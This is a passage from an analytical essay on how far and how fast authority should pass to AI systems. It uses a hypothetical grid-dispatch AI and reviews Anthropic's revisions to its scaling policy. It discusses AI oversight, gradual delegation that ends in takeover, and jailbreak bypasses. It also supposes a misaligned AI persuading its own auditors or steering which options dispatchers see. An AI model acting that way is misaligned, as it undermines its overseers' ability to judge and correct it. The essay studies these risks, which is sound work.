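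Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since the failure. If this holds up, a single good result can undo most of the caution that a failure creates. But those 11 cases came from just six people, and overall participants did no better after seeing a visible failure than before.

### Do people make an AI's decisions worse?

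So far, the supervisors have merely failed to help. Some evidence suggests that they do harm, which strengthens the case for removing them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

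One set of experiments shows the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, while people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. When classifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

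Most of that AI was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The results also varied widely between experiments.

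In a similar case from medicine, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians with and without a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study's 50 physicians had a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than those without it.

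These studies are good evidence against making a weaker decision-maker approve routine work, but they provide much less evidence about a supervisor whose job is to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a dispatcher wrongly blocks one good instruction in 100, causing 50 units of harm each time, and stops one disaster in every 10,000 instructions, which would have caused 10,000 units. On average she causes 0.5 units of harm per instruction and prevents 1, so she is worth having. But about 95 per cent of experiments with 500 instructions would contain no disaster, so they would show only the harm she causes.

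### Watching for gradual delegation

Each reduction in supervision may be sensible on its own. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to nobody really deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

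*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) examines decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Suppose five people sit on a grid emergency board and any three can approve a plan. If AIs take two of the seats, one person and the two AIs can approve a plan. If the board then shrinks to one person and two AIs, and any two members can decide, the AIs no longer need the person. Counting the people in the smallest decisive groups would reveal this change even if every vote so far had been unanimous.

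An AI can also gain influence without a vote by shaping which options people see. Dispatchers might reject half of its plans, which would make their override rate look healthy, and still choose only among plans it prefers. To detect this, an auditor would have to find out which options the dispatchers never saw.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure, along with tests of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The tests seem more useful for the grid, because dispatchers could run it by hand for a day and see what happens. Their model doesn't give a numerical threshold at which delegation becomes dangerous.

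### When the AI advises on its own promotion

The AI on probation probably knows more about its work than anyone else, so the ministry will be tempted to ask it whether the stage should end, and may also have it summarise the record. Even an honest AI would be a poor judge, because a fault that makes it misread the state of the network could also make it misread its own mistakes.

The AI might also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes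 of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

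Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could sway the people whose job is to audit it, but they didn't test this. They instructed their AI to persuade paid volunteers about public policy. An official who knows the grid and can check the logs may be harder to persuade. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That would do little to protect the ministry, because a minister has to be convinced only on the day of signing, and the AI keeps its new authority after the minister's enthusiasm fades.

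The ministry could still use the AI's knowledge by asking it for specific records and having people, or a different developer's model, interpret them. Limiting the length of its answers would also help. The ministry shouldn't let the AI choose which incidents go into the summary, because that would give the AI control of the agenda even if it wrote nothing persuasive.

### People who trust too little

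Good performance doesn't always win people over. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that people sometimes ignore good advice because they dislike automation. A ministry might therefore keep a stage going far too long after one visible error.

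Professionals also don't always copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians with and without a chatbot's assessment and found no detectable difference in how they diagnosed or treated patients. People can also improve the results when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining people with AI models made the most accurate diagnoses in a study of more than 2,100 medical cases. But the people in those groups contributed independent diagnoses, which is very different from one tired person confirming a machine's answer.

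The public may also resist. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a political backlash. Opposition to data centres is mostly about electricity bills and land, so it is weak evidence of how people feel about an AI's authority. Public opposition also affects a formal promotion more than it affects a dispatcher who has stopped reading instructions, because voters hear about the promotion.

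The strongest objection to waiting is that the supervision may be worthless. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those. Adding human review after the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. With the calm-year numbers, finishing the stage is worthwhile only if it has at least a 24 per cent chance of finding any hidden fault that exists. If the dispatchers have stopped checking and nothing else in the stage would reveal the fault, the minister who wants to skip the stage is right on those numbers.

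But the minister can also change that 24 per cent calculation by improving the supervision. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of individual permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they suggest that people still read when a decision is substantial. The dispatchers could leave routine switching to an automated check and spend their shift on a few plans with large consequences. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, although the researchers caution that this doesn't show cause and effect. The ministry could then plant faulty plans among the real ones and see whether the dispatchers catch enough of them to justify another year.

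## Have AI companies kept their promises to wait?

The energy ministry could promise to finish every stage, but the promise would be hard to keep once waiting became expensive. AI companies have already made similar promises. Since 2023, several have published policies that list the safeguards they will have in place before they build or release more capable models. These policies mostly govern training and release, so they aren't full staged handovers. But some of their thresholds concern AI that does the company's own research, and the companies wrote them while competing with one another, so they are the closest thing to a real test of whether institutions keep promises to wait.

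The longest paper trail belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has revised eight times since September 2023.

### How the promise to pause disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, while ASL-4 and above were left mostly for later. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to wait to deploy or store a model unless the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the stricter safeguards were already in place.

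| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments, with a pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the pause, but requires full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Drops protection against sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the pause with public goals and promises that depend on rivals |
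| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI-accelerated research |

The rule was tested once, in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model was below the ASL-3 threshold. As the policy intended, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. This may well be right, but because Anthropic changed the standard in the month it took effect, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

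By early 2026, AI models were close to the next thresholds. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which turned the old safeguards for advanced models into recommendations for the whole industry that the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. Its stated reason is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

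Some of Anthropic's promises still hold whatever its rivals do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company must keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on.

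### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same wording for all three. The first two situations involve "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

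In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that strong argument for its own model. Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it does.

In the third situation, a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for about the same cost or less. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

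These promises fit the payoff tables for the two ministries quite well. The first covers a large lead, where waiting is safe, and the second covers a rival that waits. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, where the temptation to skip stages is strongest. That also seems to be the most likely case. Dario Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make large leads rare. The second promise requires good evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 70 per cent chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have only a 24 per cent chance of getting it about all four.

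When the evidence is unclear, the company may proceed. But if it wants to go ahead with a dangerous model on the ground that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its risk report must compare its safeguards with the rivals' and describe what it has done to alert the public and seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the report.

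### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He has given the fullest account of the decision, though he is not a disinterested judge, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted the policies to push companies into useful safety work, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

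Karnofsky's first complaint about the old policy is that its later targets were out of reach. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then except by pausing, potentially for years. RAND had concluded that its own highest security level, designed to stop the most capable states, was not currently possible. Work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but for ASL-4 staff could either try long shots or make small improvements and hope that models would take longer than expected to cross the threshold.

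He also thinks that the commitment to pause distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have severely damaged the business. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe that the company made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want to keep testing its restraint. In the cost-of-waiting rule, a severe penalty for finding a fault can lower *d*, because the people running the stage know about the penalty.

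Karnofsky's third argument is that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity and would not be tempted to join it, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks a pause would not work well as a warning, because there is a wide grey zone between failing to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but he has little confidence that anyone can define that situation in advance.

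Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly succeeded, and credits it with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Many departments with other priorities had to co-operate to build these defences, and a published target got them to do so. Some readers doubted that this was much of a success. One guessed that about ten hours' work would get round the restrictions on any model. A researcher who had found a jailbreak replied that the best-known one involved a chemical weapon, which the defences didn't cover, and that breaking the defences against biological weapons had taken more like 40 hours, after which Anthropic fixed the flaw.

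He concludes that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable, and the new policy provides a little evidence for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The company finished in October, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal did not require anyone to delay a model.

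### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics were more upset by what Anthropic employees had said about the old policy than by the new one. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding, like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. He had also warned for years that no company could meet the ASL-4 security targets, and employees had told him he didn't understand computer security. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

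The critics mainly argue that a promise to pause under some condition isn't a commitment if whoever made it can delete the condition when it arrives. One compared it to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and shares them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments were at issue, replied that the policy's requirements were clear and that he had only described them, without making any claim about whether they might change. This is a fair reading of his words, but someone deciding whether to trust a company mainly wants to know what it will do.

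Karnofsky replies partly by pointing to the policy's text, which had always allowed revision and included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. METR's original 2023 proposal also included an escape clause. A company could carry on if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic never invoked such a clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to, but expected that nobody would be alarmed and other companies would learn they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient. A critic could reasonably say that they learned this anyway when Anthropic changed its policy.

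He also denies that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He thinks revising the policy should be somewhat difficult, but easier than it was this time, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong.

The year of friction is evidence that the promise had some force, but outsiders couldn't see that friction. The revisions Anthropic published in March and May 2025 both kept the pause, and anyone who relied on them didn't know that Karnofsky, a senior adviser, was already working to replace it. Smaller changes have also been quick, with four revisions between February and July 2026. Under the present rules, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust,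 and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect.

Karnofsky is probably right that the old targets were badly designed, and the critics are right that people had good reason to take them as promises. The energy ministry faces a similar problem, because it has to choose its stages years before it knows which tests will be feasible. If it can't revise a bad test, it may be stuck with one that finds nothing, but dispatchers and customers have little reason to rely on a schedule whose tests the ministry can revise at will.

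### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had already written clauses about competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

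OpenAI's clause made a promise and allowed an exception if a rival misbehaved. Anthropic's 2026 appendix leaves the company free by default and adds a promise that applies if rivals behave well or are far behind. Like the difference between the approval and veto stages on the grid, this determines what happens when nobody can establish the facts. If the facts about a rival are in doubt, OpenAI's wording should keep the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's lets the company go ahead. OpenAI's version looks better as written, but the company would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, and because nobody has had to use the clause, we know little about how well those conditions would work in practice.

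### Shortened tests

Companies can also keep a promise to test while giving testers less time. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-4o's safety testing to about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. The company replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but a few days of testing can't reveal problems that take a month to appear.

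Anthropic disclosed some smaller lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The company said the delay had produced better tests, and it doubled the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush. A three-day delay is trivial, and a deadline that makes tests worse is a bad one. Still, Anthropic extended the deadline after missing it, and the company itself both gave the reason and approved the change.

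### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have without significant help from AI, and that help is plausibly a major reason for the faster pace. The July revision added that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to mark the point at which acceleration becomes self-reinforcing.

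On 10 November 2026, in an amended document for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, the outside evaluator METR had estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, but the range was too wide to show whether it had crossed a threshold of exactly double. METR also judged that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company's rules required and which it published in August, had understated the acceleration.

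Anthropic's old policy, version 2.1, had a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. By Karnofsky's account, crossing it without the matching safeguards would have required a pause or a slowdown, which could have been ruinous. The old and new definitions differ, so it isn't certain that the old rule would have applied in November. But Anthropic announced that it had reached the sort of capability the pause was for only about nine months after dropping the pause.

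Karnofsky could take this as support. With no pause required, Anthropic admitted crossing a line when the evidence didn't force it to, whereas a company afraid of the consequences might have argued for the low end of METR's range. The critics could answer that the admission was easy to make because so little follows from it. Both can be true, and a share offering also gives a company legal reasons to disclose risks, so we can't credit the new policy with all of the candour. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

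### Six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its CEO, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. According to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and no incident had prompted the decision.

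Other measures came with the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it develops a new frontier model before using that model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

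Some readers suspected the delay was partly for show, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though moving 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Another reader pointed out that a false claim this public would be a serious scandal if an employee exposed it, and the company's policy promises to protect staff who report problems. METR's evaluators, who now have access much like that of employees, might also be able to check.

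Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. This is a probationary stage, because the model works but doesn't yet get one kind of authority. The restriction covers only capability research, so the company could presumably use the model for safety work or have people test it in the meantime.

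### How much time would waiting buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
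| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For the six-week delay in pretraining, the group estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later.

These are medians from very wide distributions, and they rest on generous assumptions. The estimate for the legal waiting period assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If it applied only to "significantly" better models, a company might avoid it by taking many small steps, just as the ministry could extend its AI's scope one region at a time. The estimate for the 14-day period assumes that it stays in place throughout the rapid progress, though Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The estimate of two or three days for the pretraining delay assumes that other research continues as usual, and the group thinks this figure is slightly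 too low.

A 14-day waiting period for every new model could matter more than a single six-week delay to pretraining. While Anthropic delays pretraining, its researchers can keep finding better methods, so the run starts late but probably from a better place. A waiting period that applies to every new model means researchers always work with slightly old tools. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research every year. With tools that are 14 days old, research goes about 3 per cent slower than it would with the newest ones. If the speed doubles every month, it goes about 28 per cent slower. The rule therefore slows research most during an explosion of progress, when people would most want it to.

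A longer wait also lets people learn more. The grid fault that occurs on average once in 200 days would have about a 7 per cent chance of appearing in 14 days and a 26 per cent chance in 60. A company can run thousands of copies at once, so it might find some faults much sooner than the ministry could with its single grid. But it wouldn't find faults that appear only after a long project, or only when the model is training its successor.

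The AI Futures Project welcomes both waiting periods but wants longer ones. It disagrees with Amodei about the scale of the problem and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind the voluntary steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices because employees and customers ask for them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this tactic but points out that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also encourages its rivals to race.

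Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish such frameworks. But these rules only cover documentation, and it is much too early to know whether any rival will match a delay if doing so sets it back six weeks.

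### Rules and discretion

If we count only delays, discretion has a better record than the old rule. Anthropic removed the rule before it had stopped any model for long. Nine months later, the company delayed a model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to.

But the comparison makes discretion look better than it is. We know about the delay Anthropic chose, but not how often it considered waiting and decided against it. The delay was also only six weeks, while the old rule might have required one that, by Karnofsky's estimate, could have lasted years. And Anthropic chose when to wait. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close, but he evidently thought the company could tolerate the delay. A company that had fallen behind or was running out of money might have the same worries about its model and decide not to wait.

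The rules that survived were easy to follow. Anthropic kept its jailbreak defences and its reports, and dropped the commitment that could have stopped its main business. Rules may still be useful. The defences might not exist without one, and a small rule that a company keeps may do more good than a large one that it abandons. On that reasoning, a fixed wait of 60 days would be a better promise than a pause of unknown length, because everyone can see in advance what the company would give up, and nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait applies.

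Anthropic's promise to wait faces a modest test in January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the original announcement, because Anthropic would be giving up time it had told its staff and investors it expected to use. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard the company set and who checked that it was met.

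## Can an institution bind itself to a schedule?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the right to enforce it. The economist Thomas Schelling found the same weakness in promises people make to themselves. He observed in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that the law will enforce a promise to another person but not a vow to give up smoking. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so a smoker who promises himself to quit can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette.

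People get around this with precommitments, which are arrangements made in advance that make it impossible or unpleasant to change course later. For example, they put the alarm clock across the room or give a friend their car keys. Schelling (1984), *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, describes a smoker who deters himself from smoking on impulse by committing to pay $100 to a political candidate he despises for any cigarette he smokes without twenty-four hours' notice.

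Schelling saw two problems with binding commitments that also apply to governments. The first is that somebody has to want to enforce the commitment. A lender will chase a borrower who doesn't pay, but nobody else loses anything if a man skips the twenty push-ups he vowed to do. The second is that a commitment that is very hard to escape can do harm when circumstances change. A smoker who has bound himself to quit may learn that he is dying of something else, or a man who asked the state to revoke his driving licence may need to drive in an emergency.

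Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard image of precommitment in a 1979 book, but later came to doubt that constitutions work the same way. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says he was influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that politicians only ever try to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but he also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. Similarly, an energy minister who writes a five-year schedule mostly binds the next minister, who never agreed to it and will have the power to change it. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines what could hold a government to its constitution in place of ropes, since a popular president may have little immediate reason to obey a constitution that gets in the way.

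The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks his students how the sailors know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who begs to be released (Pelc, 2026, *Ulysses Unbound*). In the story this is easy, because everyone knows what the Sirens do. It is harder on the power grid, where a minister who wants to suspend the veto during a storm may be panicking, but may also know things that whoever wrote the schedule didn't.

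Plans can also fail when nobody panics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a sensible government whose goals never change can still abandon the plan that was best at the outset. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't build dams to protect them. People know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the best choice left. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best decision at every point but still gets a result it didn't want, because people acted on what they expected it to do.

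The grid company could put the ministry in the same position. If it expects the ministry to end the veto stage early, it will stop training dispatchers. Six months later, the remaining dispatchers are overworked, the stage has become expensive to run, and ending it early is the best choice left. If the company had expected the ministry to keep to the schedule, it would have kept training dispatchers, and the ministry would have had less reason to end the stage early. Much of the benefit of a binding schedule therefore comes from how others act when they expect it to last.

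### Putting a price on an override

A schedule that nobody can break would be dangerous in an emergency. Lohmann (1992) analysed a compromise for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker will do too little to help the economy after a bad shock. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, although doing so would also harm the government. The banker can ignore the government's wishes after a small shock, because dismissal would do the government more harm than good. After an extreme shock, the government would be better off dismissing the banker, so the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed.

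The ministry could use a simpler version, in which the minister can override the schedule at any time but takes a fixed penalty of 25. In the crisis year used for the earlier one-institution rule, waiting loses 48 and finishing the stage is worth 30, so skipping appears to gain 18. That is less than the penalty, so the minister keeps to the schedule. In a grave crisis, waiting loses 100 and skipping appears to gain 70, so the minister accepts the penalty and skips the stage.

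The override cost makes sense only if ministers tend to overrate skipping. If skipping in the moderate crisis really were worth 18, the cost would do harm by preventing it. A minister might overrate skipping by forgetting that a storm takes the AI outside its tested conditions. In the earlier example, this raised the value of finishing the stage from 30 to 60, so a minister who forgot it would overrate skipping by 30.

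| Case | Skipping looks worth | Cost the minister feels | Decision | Skipping is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate crisis | 18 | 25 | Wait | −12 |
| Grave crisis | 70 | 25 | Skip | 40 |
| Moderate crisis, exaggerated | 26 | 25 | Skip | −12 |
| Moderate crisis, others pay most of the cost | 18 | 5 | Skip | −12 |

If the report is honest and the minister bears the whole cost, the override price of 25 leads to the right decision in both crises. The ideal price here would be 30, the size of the usual mistake, because the minister would then skip the stage only when skipping had a real benefit. At a price above 70, the minister would keep the stage even in the grave crisis. If the 25 goes into a fund for customers, the country loses nothing, but if it consists of wasted time and disruption, the benefit of skipping in the grave crisis falls from 40 to 15.

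A small exaggeration is enough to defeat this arrangement. An adviser only has to report the cost of waiting as 56 instead of 48, and few people could check the difference in the middle of a storm. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* offers a partial answer. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule for controlling a biased but well-informed official is a limit with an escape clause. The official may do anything up to the limit but must request an audit to go beyond it. On the grid, the minister could cut the veto period from ten minutes to five without asking anyone, but would have to let outside engineers examine the outage records before suspending it. When audits are expensive, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests.

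A penalty also fails when it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. If the ministry pays a fine out of its budget, the minister may feel only a fifth of it. In the moderate crisis, the schedule holds only if the minister feels more than 18 of the 25. Requiring the minister to defend the order in person in parliament within a week might work better than a large fine on the department.

The same override penalty would outweigh the 12 that each ministry gained by skipping in the original race. But a ministry that adopts it while its rival remains free to skip would end at −42 instead of −30, so competition gives the ministry a reason not to adopt it.

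### Laws and votes

The obvious way to make a schedule binding is to pass a law. A minister who wants to skip a stage then has to persuade parliament in public, which takes time and lets opponents object. This hinders an impatient minister, but not if fear has made parliament just as impatient. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a Senate vote of 98 to 1. A law also does little about gradual delegation unless it defines the scope of the AI's authority and requires someone to measure it.

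An ordinary majority can't repeal a schedule that is written into a constitution, but even this protection can fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for. *Emergency Unamendability* points out that George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90 per cent after the September 11 attacks, and argues that an amendment to weaken the rights of terrorism suspects could well have passed. It asks whether constitutions should forbid amendments during emergencies. In Sweden, parliament must normally approve a constitutional change twice, with an election in between. That would block a change driven by a brief panic, but not one driven by a long war. A ministry that found a test in its schedule to be useless would also have to wait for the election before dropping it.

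*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) proposes a rule that makes an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and for two if it isn't. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. An emergency with steady support from 65 per cent of legislators would end after about five months.

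Ackerman expects this to help legislators who have doubts but are afraid to look weak. They can vote for the emergency at first, when it will pass anyway, and against it later. He also expects that a government needing opposition votes will be tempted to hide its mistakes, so he would give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents.

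This would work quite well against a storm exemption that drags on without good reason, but it would probably do less to limit an AI that performs well. Ackerman thinks modern societies are too divided to keep giving 80 per cent support to detention without the usual evidence. But that kind of detention has obvious victims, and a cheap and reliable electricity supply has very few, so opposition parties might willingly vote to extend the AI's authority every two months. Meanwhile, the dispatchers might find other jobs.

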